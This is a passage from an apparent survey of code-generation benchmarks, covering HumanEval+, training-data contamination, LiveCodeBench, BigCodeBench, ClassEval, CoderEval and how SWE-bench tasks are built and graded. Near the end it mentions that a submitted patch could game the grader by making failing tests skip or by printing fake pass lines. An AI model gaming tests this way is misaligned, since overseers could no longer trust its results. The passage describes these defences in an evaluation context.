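GPT-4 went from 145 solved tasks to 125, so about one in seven of its accepted programs was wrong. Austin and colleagues had found a similar rate, about one in eight, when they wrote tougher tests for 50 MBPP problems by hand. (Liu and colleagues quote the falls as relative percentages. Their largest for a single answer, 23.1%, belongs to a model that dropped from 15.9% to 12.2%.)

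Liu and colleagues also concluded that weak tests had produced incorrect model rankings. On HumanEval, WizardCoder had tied with ChatGPT and Phind had trailed ChatGPT by three tasks, but on HumanEval+ they led ChatGPT by two and six tasks. The fall in scores on HumanEval+ is well established, but the evidence for changes in rank is weaker because they depend on how the models were sampled. When the researchers sampled many random answers per task, ChatGPT beat WizardCoder on both versions of the benchmark, and Phind beat ChatGPT on both. The other reversals they list involve gaps of one or two tasks.

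A few well-chosen tests per task catch nearly as many wrong programs as the full HumanEval+ test set. When Liu and colleagues cut HumanEval+ to about 16 tests per task, GPT-4's score barely changed, at 78.0%. When they kept only enough tests to run every branch of the reference solution, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, close to its score on the original HumanEval. Covering all the code in a correct solution is therefore a poor way to choose tests that expose other programs' mistakes. The best single rule was to keep tests that had caught wrong programs from other models.

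The project later extended MBPP in the same way. MBPP+ has about 35 times as many tests as the original, according to EvalPlus, including hidden tests, which MBPP had lacked. The maintainers also checked the edited version of MBPP by hand and kept 399 problems, dropping badly formed ones, such as those with an incorrect test. In EvalPlus data for models from 2023, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 83.5% to 70.7% with the added tests, and Google's Gemini Pro's fell from 72.9% to 57.9%.

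### Solutions in the training data

Better tests don't correct for answers that were already in a model's training data. Most companies keep their training data secret, so *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) studied models whose data is public. StarCoderBase was trained on the Stack, a collection of openly licensed source code. Pythia and CodeGen-NL were trained on the Pile, a general text collection that includes code from GitHub.

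For each problem, they searched the code in these collections for programs resembling the reference solution. They first compared the solution with every passage of the same length, moving through the files one character at a time, and scored each passage by how few edits would turn it into the solution. They then compared the 500 closest passages again using Dolos, a tool teachers use to detect plagiarism, which compares the grammatical structure of programs and ignores names. For example, one MBPP solution checks whether all the numbers in a list are different. Its match in the Stack was a function called `is_simple(graph)`, which does the same thing under other names, so a search for the problem's wording would have missed it.

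Riddell and colleagues scored each problem by the higher of the two similarities and called its solution "seen" if the score was 100. By this measure, the Stack contained solutions to 18.9% of HumanEval problems and 20.8% of MBPP test problems, although its makers had already tried to remove both benchmarks by matching text. The Pile contained solutions to 12.2% of HumanEval problems and 3.6% of MBPP test problems.

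They then ranked the problems by average similarity to the ten closest programs in the training data, and compared the most similar tenth with the least similar tenth. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | MBPP, most similar | MBPP, least similar | Gap | HumanEval, most similar | HumanEval, least similar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | 72.0 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 | 31.3 | 43.7 |
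| Pythia 12B | 40.0 | 8.0 | 32.0 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 56.3 |
| CodeGen-NL 16B | 48.0 | 6.0 | 42.0 | 62.5 | 0.0 | 62.5 |

The gaps run from 32 to 62.5 percentage points. (The paper prints Pythia's MBPP gap as 42.0, but 40 minus 8 is 32.) A tenth of HumanEval is only about 16 problems, so the HumanEval figures are rough.

Simple programs are both common and easy to write, so a model could do better on the "similar" problems without having memorised anything. Riddell and colleagues could test this on MBPP because the two collections contained different parts of the benchmark. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 problems whose solutions were in the Stack and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL, which had not trained on the Stack, solved 11.5% of the same 104 problems, compared with 19.6% of MBPP overall. These problems were therefore not easier in general, and exposure is the most likely reason for StarCoderBase's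 advantage.

That control works less well elsewhere. Only 18 MBPP problems had solutions in the Pile. StarCoderBase also did better on those than on the rest (55.6% against 41.1%), although only two of them were in its own "seen" set, so they may have been easy. For HumanEval, the two "seen" sets overlap too much for the comparison to separate exposure from difficulty.

"Seen" also covers more than leaked answers. Nobody copied `is_simple(graph)` from MBPP, and learning common patterns from other people's code is part of learning to program. Some matches are errors, such as the structural score of 100 between the MBPP solution for counting positive numbers in a list and a function that counts numbers that are zero or negative. The search also missed other correct answers the models may have seen, because it covered only one solution per problem and only part of each collection.

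Having similar code in the training data doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. One MBPP task is to "find the closest smaller number than n", and its reference solution returns n − 1. Similar programs appeared at least ten times in StarCoderBase's training data, but the model wrote something more complicated and failed, apparently because the task's wording didn't lead it to the familiar code.

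Removing the suspect problems lowered every model's score. With the strictest filter, StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia on MBPP shrank from 23.8 points to 13.9. The three models stayed in the same order, but this is only modest reassurance because so few models were compared.

### Problems with dates

Researchers can't search a model's training data if its maker doesn't release it. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) used dates instead. They collected problems from programming contests and recorded when each contest took place. A problem published after a model's training cutoff cannot have been in its training data. For models without a published cutoff, they used the model's release date.

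The version Jain and colleagues describe has 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024. Nearly all come from LeetCode, a site for practising job-interview questions, and AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. Each problem has 17 tests on average. LeetCode does not publish its hidden tests, so they had GPT-4 Turbo write programs that generate test inputs. They left out problems that accept several different correct answers, since comparing outputs can't grade those fairly. As in APPS, the problem statements are fairly complete, so the benchmark has few of the ambiguities that make ordinary requests hard.

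The clearest sign of contamination came from a 33-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2023. Its base version, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September. OpenAI's GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems published after its stated training cutoff of November 2023. Codestral, from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

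A month has only about 18 LeetCode problems, so one hard contest could lower a model's monthly score. But harder problems cannot explain much of the fall in DeepSeek's scores, because GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable fall over the same period. DeepSeek's researchers had noticed that their models did better on the July and August contests and acknowledged that the problems might have leaked. All the models' scores on AtCoder problems were fairly stable, which suggests that the leak mostly affected LeetCode problems.

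LiveCodeBench also revealed models that did well on HumanEval but much worse on other problems. A 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ but 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. A larger DeepSeek model with instruction training trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 4.3 points on HumanEval+ and by 16.2 points on LiveCodeBench. Most of the models with such gaps were open models given extra training to follow instructions. Base models and closed commercial models did about equally well on both benchmarks. Jain and colleagues suspected that the extra training had overfitted the open models to HumanEval's style of problem without making them better at programming generally. More tests could not have revealed this, because the programs these models wrote for HumanEval+ worked.

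Code generation is one of four tasks in LiveCodeBench. In the others, a model repairs a program that failed, predicts what a given program will return, or works out the correct output for a given input using only the problem statement. The last task tests whether the model understands the problem separately from whether it can write the code. Models that did well on one task usually did well on the rest, with correlations above 0.88, but Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 Turbo at working out outputs from the problem statement and trailed it at writing code.

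### Many libraries and two kinds of prompt

HumanEval and MBPP also cover a small part of what programmers do. Both use only Python, so *MultiPL-E* (2022) used programs to translate their problems into 18 other languages. Solutions to the problems rarely need a *library*, a package of ready-made code for jobs such as drawing charts or reading spreadsheets, while most working programmers use libraries constantly.

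BigCodeBench, released in 2024, has 1,140 tasks that require the use of software libraries. The software company Klu (2024) describes the benchmark as covering 139 libraries, with an average of 5.6 tests per task. HumanEval has more tests per task, although BigCodeBench's tests run 99% of the code's branches. The experiments with HumanEval+ showed that branch coverage alone is weak protection against wrong programs.

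Each task comes in two versions. In *Complete*, the model continues a function from a long, structured docstring. In *Instruct*, it gets a shorter request in ordinary language. The copy on Hugging Face stores both prompts with one set of hidden tests, which grades both versions. Instruct prompts can still be long. The longest in that copy has about 3,460 characters, compared with about 3,590 for the longest Complete prompt.

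The first task shows how a library requirement can make a problem artificial. The function takes a list of numbers, adds up the differences between neighbouring numbers for every possible order of the list, and returns the average of these sums. The Complete prompt also includes an instruction to shuffle each order before calculating. Every order is already included, so the shuffling has no obvious purpose beyond using Python's `random` library, and it makes the answer unpredictable. For the list 1, 2, 3, the average is about 2.67 without shuffling but can be anything from 2 to 3 with it, so a test can't require an exact value unless it also controls the randomness.

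In June 2024 GPT-4o led the BigCodeBench leaderboard with 61.1% on Complete and 51.1% on Instruct, according to Klu. Both use the same reference solutions and tests, so the ten-point difference came from the change of prompt. BigCodeBench's maintainers describe Instruct as a test of whether models can "understand human intents". But a model can also fail an Instruct task because the request omits something the tests require, and the score doesn't separate these failures from misreadings.

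BigCodeBench's maintainers published a harder subset of 148 tasks in July 2024 that they considered closer to real programming. The benchmark had results for 163 models by January 2025.

### Where the scores stand in 2026

HumanEval is saturated, meaning that leading models score so close to the maximum that the differences between them are no longer meaningful. In *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the older benchmarks on a wide range of models, four of which appear in the table. Qwen2.5-Coder is an open model from 2024, and the other three are commercial models from late 2025.

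| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench, full set | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 93.3 | 86.6 | 77.8 | 48.0 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 90.0 | 72.2 | 46.8 | 87.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 83.9 | 53.3 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 | 94.5 | 64.8 | 47.1 | 91.7 |

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.1 solved more than three times as many problems as Qwen2.5-Coder. On HumanEval they are less than four points apart, and on MBPP+ and BigCodeBench the older Qwen2.5-Coder is ahead. The MBPP+ results are particularly hard to believe. Gemini 3 Pro solved every HumanEval problem but came last of the four models on MBPP+. Even on the original MBPP it scored 71.2%, well below the 84.7% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The cause is more likely a mismatch between the model's answers and the format the grader expected than an inability to write five-line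 functions.

BigCodeBench has also stopped separating models, but at much lower scores. Yang and colleagues report 53.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, barely above the 51.1% that GPT-4o scored on Instruct eighteen months earlier, though they don't specify which version they used, so the two scores may not be comparable. Models improved greatly at almost every other kind of programming in that time, so some of the remaining failures probably come from flaws in the tasks, such as requests that omit what the tests require.

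LiveCodeBench lasted longest, but it is now saturated too. Vals AI (2026), a company that tests models independently, has archived its *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard and no longer runs new models on it. On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was first with 90.52%, and 35 other models were above 85%. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 43.44%. The order near the top has little to do with general ability, since the small GPT-5 Mini (86.61%) beat the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol (82.60%). Dating the problems also no longer protects this version against contamination, because the newest are from 2025 and a model released in 2026 may well have trained on all of them. Avoiding contamination requires a steady supply of new problems and a separate score for those published after each model's training cutoff.

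Researchers have continued to produce harder variants. *HumanEval Pro* and *MBPP Pro* add problems in which the model has to reuse its own earlier solution (covered in the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, 2025). *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extends LiveCodeBench beyond Python. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) draws on medallists from international contests to compare models with human experts. Models' contest ratings have risen fast. GPT-4 was rated 392 on Codeforces in 2023, in the bottom 5% of contestants, while *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 3471.

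Laboratories still report the older benchmarks, mostly in technical reports. Yang and colleagues present HumanEval, MBPP and BigCodeBench results in a full table, and DeepSeek's September 2026 report includes HumanEval and BigCodeBench for its base model. These tests remain most useful for base models, because these models score lower and can't yet work as agents. For the finished model, DeepSeek emphasises its Codeforces rating and the software engineering benchmark Deep-SWE. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, observes that the leading companies' release announcements have featured SWE-bench Verified, which requires a model to change an existing project, for the past two years.

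## Classes and code that depends on its project, 2023 to 2026

Most working code depends on other code, unlike the solutions to HumanEval or LiveCodeBench problems. *CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined the 100 most popular GitHub projects in Java and the 100 most popular in Python. More than 70% of the functions in these projects relied on something beyond the language and its standard library, such as an outside package, data shared with other functions, or code in another file.

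### What a test of one function misses

Suppose the school's grading software contains this class:

```
class Gradebook:
    def __init__(self):
        self.marks = []

    def add_mark(self, mark):
        self.marks.append(mark)

    def latest_mark(self):
        return self.marks[-1]

    def median(self):
        self.marks.sort()
        n = len(self.marks)
        return (self.marks[(n - 1) // 2] + self.marks[n // 2]) / 2
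```

A *method* is a function inside a class, and *fields* are the data that the methods share. The only field here is the list `self.marks`, which the *constructor*, `__init__`, creates.

The `median` method returns the right answer for any non-empty list, so it would pass a test that checks only the values it returns. But it sorts the stored list, whereas program A in the first section sorted a copy. If a teacher enters 7, 3 and 5, the latest mark should be 5, but if she asks for the median first, the program then gives the latest mark as 7. To catch this bug, a test has to call `median` and then either ask for the latest mark or check the stored list.

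Methods also call one another. A `report` method that prints the median has to use the exact name `median` and handle whatever that method returns. If the school's rounding rule is in another file, a system given only this class can't determine it.

### ClassEval and its skeletons

*ClassEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first benchmark of whole classes. The team wrote its 100 Python classes, with 412 methods, by hand to keep them out of models' training data, which took about 500 hours. The average class has 46 lines, four times as many as a HumanEval solution by their count. About three quarters of the methods use a field or call another method. The benchmark leaves out network programming, graphical interfaces and other work that is hard to check with unit tests.

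The system receives a *class skeleton*, which contains the constructor and a signature and docstring for every method, but no method bodies. This is part of the skeleton for a vending machine, with the docstring shortened and reworded:

```
class VendingMachine:
    def __init__(self):
        self.inventory = []
        self.balance = {}

    def purchase_item(self, item_name):
        """Buy one product and return the money left over.
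        item_name: should be a product in the machine
        Returns False if the product has sold out.
        Example: the machine has 10 Cokes at 1.25 and the
        balance is 1.25. Buying a Coke returns 0.0 and leaves
        {'Coke': {'price': 1.25, 'quantity': 9}}"""
```

The task already specifies most of the design. The vending machine has a set list of methods, keeps one running balance, stores each product's price and quantity under the product's name, and returns `False` when a purchase fails instead of raising an error. A programmer asked only to "write a class for a vending machine" would have to make all these choices, but the system only has to write a few lines for each method.

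The tests call methods by name and inspect fields directly, so without these decisions they would reject nearly every good answer. The skeleton makes the specification match the tests more closely, but only by removing design from the task.

The docstring doesn't say what should happen when a customer has too little money or asks for a product that the machine has never stocked. One hidden test checks the second case by trying to buy a pizza, and it requires `False`. The constructor printed in the paper also makes the inventory a list and the balance a dictionary (a table of names and values), while the example needs the inventory to be a dictionary and the balance to be a number. This mistake wouldn't affect a grade, because the tests in the paper overwrite both fields before they call any method, but a person who created a new machine and put in a coin would probably get an error.

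### Method tests and class tests

Each method has eight tests on average. They call the method on its own and often check the fields as well as the returned value, which can catch more errors. For example, a `purchase_item` that did nothing and returned `False` would pass the check that buying a Coke returns 0.0, because Python treats `False` and 0.0 as equal. It would fail the next check, that nine Cokes are left.

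Class tests call several methods in sequence. One inserts a coin, buys a Coke, restocks ten more and then checks that the display reads "Coke - $1.25 [19]". A class counts as correct only if it passes all its method tests and class tests.

Four people who had not written the skeletons or the tests wrote the reference solutions. Because they also had the tests to work from, their solutions are not a good check on whether the skeletons contained enough information.

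### Scores on methods and classes

Du and colleagues tested 11 models with three strategies. In *holistic* generation, the model writes the whole class at once. In *incremental* generation, it writes one method at a time and sees the methods it has already written. In *compositional* generation, it also writes one method at a time but sees only the constructor and the other methods' signatures. The table gives the percentage each model got right using its best strategy, with one answer and no randomness.

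| Model | HumanEval | ClassEval, methods | ClassEval, whole classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.4 | 62.5 | 37.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.9 | 52.5 | 27.0 |
| WizardCoder | 59.8 | 35.5 | 11.0 |
| Instruct-StarCoder | 34.1 | 23.4 | 10.0 |
| SantaCoder | 14.6 | 27.3 | 10.0 |
| PolyCoder | 6.1 | 14.6 | 3.0 |

The HumanEval scores come from other researchers' work, so GPT-4's differs slightly from the EvalPlus figure. WizardCoder solved four times as many HumanEval problems as SantaCoder but completed only one more class. HumanEval scores therefore poorly predicted the weaker models' performance on classes.

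Scores drop from methods to classes partly because every method in a class must be correct. If GPT-4 had a 62.5% chance of getting each method right, independently of the others, it would complete a class of four methods only 15% of the time (0.625⁴ ≈ 0.15). It completed 37% because its mistakes clustered in particular classes. A low class score is therefore weak evidence that a model has trouble making methods work together.

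Du and colleagues rely partly on a different comparison, saying that every model did worse on ClassEval's methods than on HumanEval, but their own chart contradicts this for three small models, SantaCoder, PolyCoder and InCoder. A comparison within ClassEval is more convincing. All the models did best on methods that call no other method in the class. On methods that call one or two others, they were right only about 28% of the time on average.

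Only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did best when they wrote the whole class at once. With five attempts per task, GPT-4 completed 6 to 9 more of the 100 classes this way than with the other strategies. SantaCoder completed 7 more classes with the incremental strategy than when it wrote the whole class at once, and CodeGeeX, another small model, completed 9 more. Du and colleagues suggest that the weaker models lost track of information in the middle of long prompts. Seeing their own earlier methods helped some models, but WizardCoder and Instruct-StarCoder did better without seeing them, perhaps because mistakes in one method led to mistakes in the next.

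Most errors that stopped a generated class were either an `AttributeError` (52%), which often means the code used a field or method that doesn't exist, or a `TypeError` (32%), such as a call with the wrong kind of value. In one task about body mass index, the constructor stores the healthy ranges for men and women in separate dictionaries. GPT-3.5 looked for the women's range in the men's dictionary, and the program stopped. Its code would have worked if both ranges had been in one dictionary, which is arguably the more natural design.

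### Repairing the skeletons

In *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that errors in ClassEval had caused some of the failures on it. Some docstrings were incomplete, some types were wrong, and some skeletons didn't match the reference solutions. Some tests depended on the time, on random numbers or on files left by earlier tests. They fixed these problems and ran eight models on the original and repaired versions. The table shows the percentage of classes that five of the models completed.

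| Model | Holistic, original | Holistic, repaired | Incremental, original | Incremental, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45 | 47 | 23 | 46 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 36 | 45 | 19 | 29 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 44 | 44 | 37 | 50 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 47 | 55 | 41 | 53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25 | 57 | 27 | 59 |

On the original benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 seemed to do twice as well when it wrote the whole class at once as when it wrote one method at a time. After the repairs, it did equally well with both strategies. Across all eight models, the average advantage of holistic over incremental generation fell from about 10 points to 5, so errors in the benchmark's text accounted for part of the original gap. Liang and colleagues think faulty skeletons hurt incremental generation more because each method built on earlier ones that the model had written from bad information.

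The repairs also added information, including input descriptions and more worked examples, so the new tasks are easier as well as fairer. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose 32 points, far more than the other models' scores, so a mechanical mismatch with the original version probably caused much of the gain.

Liang and colleagues then gave the models visible tests for each method and up to three chances to repair it, but still scored them on the hidden tests. The best result rose to 71% of classes, and every model gained between 12 and 26 points over its best earlier strategy. Some models that had failed half the classes could write most of them once they had precise requirements and a way to check their work. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra information in the tests and how much came from trying again.

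They attribute the remaining failures to a "composition gap", since gpt-oss-120B got 91% of methods right but only 71% of classes. However, independent mistakes in a class of four methods would produce almost the same result (0.91⁴ ≈ 0.69). Better evidence for the gap is that most models' completion rates were 8 to 16 percentage points lower for classes in which one method calls another than for classes in which none does.

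### Longer classes from merged code

In *ClassEval-Pro*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) automated the construction of class tasks. They collected classes from GitHub repositories created since January 2025 and used a language model to combine them into 300 longer ones, with about 115 lines and nine methods each. A model also wrote the tests, and three model judges checked that the tests matched the skeletons. The model that wrote each reference solution could see the tests, so, again, a passing solution doesn't prove that the skeleton alone is enough to solve the task. Human experts did, however, do a final check of the descriptions.

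The requests are invented, although the source code is real. For example, the paper describes a combination of a database query builder and a game player's inventory, which few people would want in one class.

When the models wrote each class all at once, Qwen3-480B completed 45.6% of the classes, Kimi-K2 45.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.7% and GPT-5.1 27.9%. GPT-5.1 also trailed a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters (40.5%). GPT-5.1 scored 87% on LiveCodeBench, so its low score here more likely reflects the experiment's settings than its ability to program. It reached 37.3% when it started with the methods that others depend on. The highest score with one answer was Gemini's 48.4%, which it achieved by writing the high-level methods first.

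Writing the pieces separately hurt performance far more than it had in ClassEval, with Gemini's score falling to 1.3%. In this version the model wrote even the imports and the class definition in isolation, so names could easily fail to match between parts. In one failure, the constructor stored `_session_id`, but another method looked for `session_id`.

Chen, Xie and colleagues also had people examine 500 classes that were only partly correct. They attributed 56% to faulty logic, 38% to broken dependencies and under 1% to syntax errors. One of the logic errors was raising `ValueError` for an unknown option when the tests required `KeyError`. Either exception is reasonable here, so this is a mistake only if the skeleton makes clear which one to raise.

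### Real classes without their projects

Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, took 400 classes from real Python projects, removed the method bodies and had seven models fill them in. The models passed 84 to 89% of the tests on ClassEval but 25 to 34% on the real classes. These are percentages of individual tests, so they aren't comparable with GPT-4's 37%, which is the percentage of classes that passed every test.

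Half the real classes came from an older dataset that many models have probably trained on, and half came from repositories created after 31 March 2025. Six of the seven models did about equally well on both halves, so there is little sign that memorised code helped. But the older dataset stores functions separately, so the models may never have seen those classes whole.

The gap of more than 50 points reflects missing context as well as programming ability, because the models never saw the rest of the project. One example in the paper is a class that works out which subdomain a web request is for. Its first method should return "the domain that will be used to identify the subdomain part". The original calls `get_domain()`, a function from outside the class that the skeleton doesn't mention, so even an experienced programmer with only the skeleton would have to guess.

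The tests may add to the problem. Rahman and colleagues generated them with Pynguin, a program that writes tests from existing code. Such tests can capture incidental details of the original code, and the researchers did not establish that the tests reflect what each class was meant to do. They also found that the tests for real classes often checked details of types, while those for ClassEval mostly compared simple values. Failed assertions, where the code runs but a check fails, made up 72% of errors on ClassEval, while nearly half of the errors on the real classes were `AttributeError`s.

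Removing every docstring lowered the models' pass rates on real classes by only 0.4 to 3.1 points. The drop may have been this small because many tests depended on facts that the docstrings didn't contain. If the main difficulty had been turning a description into code, removing the docstrings would probably have lowered the pass rates more.

Rahman and colleagues argue that missing context explains only part of the gap, since it was almost as large for classes with few links to other code. They concede that they can't fully separate the two causes. *Natural Language to Class-level Code Generation by Iterative Tool-augmented Reasoning over Repository* introduced RepoClassBench, which provides the best evidence that context matters. Its tasks are classes inside real repositories, and by Rahman and colleagues' account models started at a similar 24 to 34% on the Python ones. Scores rose by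 40 to 54 points when the models could use tools to explore the repository and revise their answers, which would not have happened if the models couldn't write classes.

### Levels of dependency in CoderEval

CoderEval, which appeared six months before ClassEval, tests models on functions within their original projects. It has 230 Python tasks from 43 projects and 230 Java tasks from 10. Yu and colleagues sorted the tasks by each function's most distant dependency.

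| Level | What the function needs | Example from the grading software |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | Built-in functions | `len` |
| Standard library | Modules that come with the language | Python's `statistics` |
| Public library | Packages that anyone can install | A package for drawing charts |
| Class | Other parts of the same class | `self.marks` |
| File | Code elsewhere in the same file | A constant for the pass mark |
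| Project | Code in other files | The school's rounding rule |

They count only functions at the first two levels as standalone, so their figure of more than 70% includes functions that depend only on a public package. The share that depends on the project's own code must be smaller.

The system receives a signature and a docstring, and researchers can also give it the surrounding code. The grader inserts the answer into the project and runs the project's own tests, plus extra tests the first author wrote to cover more of the code. All three models Yu and colleagues tested, including ChatGPT, did substantially better on standalone functions than on functions that depend on other code. The benchmark probably understates the difference in real projects, because it excludes functions that refer to ten or more outside names.

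Every task also has two docstrings, the original and a new one written by an experienced engineer. Yu and colleagues added the new one because they wanted wording that the models couldn't have memorised. They found that the choice of docstring affected the scores, although the function and its tests stayed the same.

### Completing code across files

Other 2023 benchmarks tested the kind of suggestion an editor makes while a programmer types. *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests systems on completing a line, a call to another part of the project, or a whole function body. Its method alternates between searching the repository for similar code and generating an answer. In every setting, this improved on completion from the current file alone by more than 10%.

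*RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) tests code retrieval and code completion separately and together, in Python and Java. In the first task, the system picks the most relevant snippets from other files. In the second, it receives the context and predicts the next line. The third task combines both steps. Testing the steps separately makes it easier to tell whether a wrong line came from poor retrieval or from failure to use relevant context.

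A model can often guess the next line of code without looking at another file, so scores on next-line completion are hard to interpret. *CrossCodeEval* (2023) analyses Python, Java, TypeScript and C# code to find places where the correct completion depends on another file. Models were significantly more accurate when given code from other files, but even the best model with the best method of searching for that code still made many mistakes.

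Both benchmarks compare the answer's text with the original. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), for instance, reports RepoBench scores for exact match, edit similarity and CodeBLEU. These measures have the faults that led researchers to start running code in 2021, but they are easier to defend here because a single line usually can't run by itself, and a programmer who accepts a suggestion wants roughly the line she was about to type.

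The models also received little context. In the tests for *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), each model could see at most 512 tokens (short pieces of text) from other files, or a few dozen lines of code. A simple keyword search chose them, so the scores depend on that search as well as on the model, which could not open another file if the search missed the right one.

### Running tests inside the repository

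DevEval gives a model a real repository and a written request, then grades its answer by running tests. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-3.5 solved at most 42% of the tasks in one attempt, compared with 68.9% on HumanEval in Du and colleagues' chart. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different experiments.

According to a second paper with the short title *DevEval* (2024), the comments in real projects make poor specifications because they are often vague and unlike the requirements that developers work from. Thirteen developers therefore spent a total of 674 hours writing new descriptions for the benchmark's code, which still comes from real projects. *GraphCodeAgent* (2025) puts the benchmark at 1,825 tasks from 117 repositories, so each description took about 22 minutes on average.

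*EvoCodeBench* (2024) describes a similar benchmark whose creators planned to add new tasks about every six months, which would limit contamination.

### Why issue resolution drew more attention

These benchmarks showed that a high HumanEval score is a poor predictor of how well a model handles code with many dependencies, and that models struggle with such code partly because they lack information they need. Companies never adopted them as headline scores. Developers of open models did report RepoBench and CrossCodeEval results in early 2024, but SWE-bench had appeared in October 2023, two months after ClassEval.

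The amount of work involved was probably one reason. ClassEval took five hours of work per class, and DevEval needed a team of developers to write its requests. SWE-bench took its descriptions and tests from the history of existing projects, so it could include thousands of tasks without anyone writing new descriptions or tests.

Its tasks also looked more like real programming work. People report bugs every day, but hardly anyone gives a programmer a finished class skeleton with an example for every method, because preparing one already takes much of the thinking. Once agents could search a repository for themselves, fewer users needed a model to work from a few hundred tokens of supplied context, which is what the earlier kind of benchmark tested.

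Skipping this middle step made failures harder to diagnose. When a model fails to resolve an issue, the score doesn't show whether it looked in the wrong file, misunderstood the request or wrote bad code. Rahman and colleagues give this as a reason to test classes separately. The system also has to guess names and return values when it works from an issue, which it didn't have to do with the skeleton.

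## SWE-bench and real GitHub issues, 2023

Each SWE-bench task comes from a fix already recorded in a software project. Jimenez and colleagues released 2,294 of these tasks in October 2023 and tested the strongest language models of the time on them. The best, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 45 (1.96%).

### Turning pull requests into tasks

A merged pull request that closes an issue provides nearly everything a benchmark task needs. The issue describes the problem, and the *base commit*, the version of the project just before the change, is the code to repair. The pull request's changes to ordinary files are a reference solution, and its changes to test files are the tests. The maintainers accepted both when they merged the pull request. The projects' own contributors wrote this material, often years earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI.

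Jimenez and colleagues started from the most downloaded packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, because popular projects tend to have clear rules for contributors and plenty of tests. They chose 12 projects and collected about 93,000 pull requests. A pull request became a candidate if the maintainers had merged it, a phrase such as "fixes #24" linked it to an issue, and it changed a file with a word like "test" in its path. A script separated the test files from the rest and joined the titles and descriptions of the linked issues into a problem statement. It put discussion from before the fix began in a separate field, which the experiments did not use.

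The researchers then ran every candidate. For each release of each project, they set up an environment by hand with the right Python version and packages. A script installed the base commit, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the reference solution and ran them again. The researchers dropped about half of the candidates because of errors in installing or running the code. They also dropped any candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, because its tests could not distinguish fixed code from the original.

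Jimenez and colleagues also removed candidates whose first test run produced an `ImportError` or `AttributeError`, which often means that a test used a name that didn't exist yet. If the new tests call a function that the reference solution introduced, a solution that gives the function a different name will fail. They thought such tasks might be impossible even for human developers. The filter covers only names, so a test could still require some other detail that the issue doesn't mention.

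| Project | Purpose | Pull requests collected | Candidates | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | Websites | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| SymPy | Algebra | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
| scikit-learn | Machine learning | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 |
| Astropy | Astronomy | 9,469 | 1,016 | 95 |
| Flask | Small web applications | 2,434 | 107 | 11 |
| All 12 projects | | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 |

About one pull request in 40 passed the filters. Django supplies 37% of the tasks, so a SWE-bench score depends heavily on how well a system handles that project. The filters also favour work in which somebody filed an issue, linked the fix to it and wrote a test, and much real programming isn't done that way.

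The projects average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests. The average issue has 195 words, and the average reference solution adds or removes 32.8 lines in 1.7 files. A few very large changes raise the solution averages. The median solution changes about 15 lines in a single function, so the difficulty usually lies in knowing which lines to change.

### How the harness grades a patch

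The evaluation harness resets the project to its base commit, installs it, adds the hidden tests and applies the system's patch. If the patch is malformed, the harness tries to repair it, and the system scores zero if it still doesn't apply. The harness then runs the test files that the original pull request changed and compares the results with lists stored from a run with the reference solution. Every test listed as FAIL_TO_PASS or PASS_TO_PASS must pass, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. The harness ignores tests that fail even with the reference solution.

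The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests, so in most tasks only one test checks whether the patch fixed the problem. The PASS_TO_PASS tests come only from the files that the pull request touched, so a patch could break a distant part of the project and still count as resolving the issue.

The current grading code, documented in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, labels a patch "partial" if it passes some of the FAIL_TO_PASS tests and breaks nothing, but only patches labeled "full" count as resolved. A skipped FAIL_TO_PASS test counts as a failure, because otherwise a patch could succeed by making all of them skip. The harness also checks the test program's exit status, since a patch can print its own lines reporting a pass. Each evaluation now runs in a Docker container, a sealed environment that behaves the same on different computers, according to SWE-bench's *Evaluation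 Guide*.

### One task from issue to verdict

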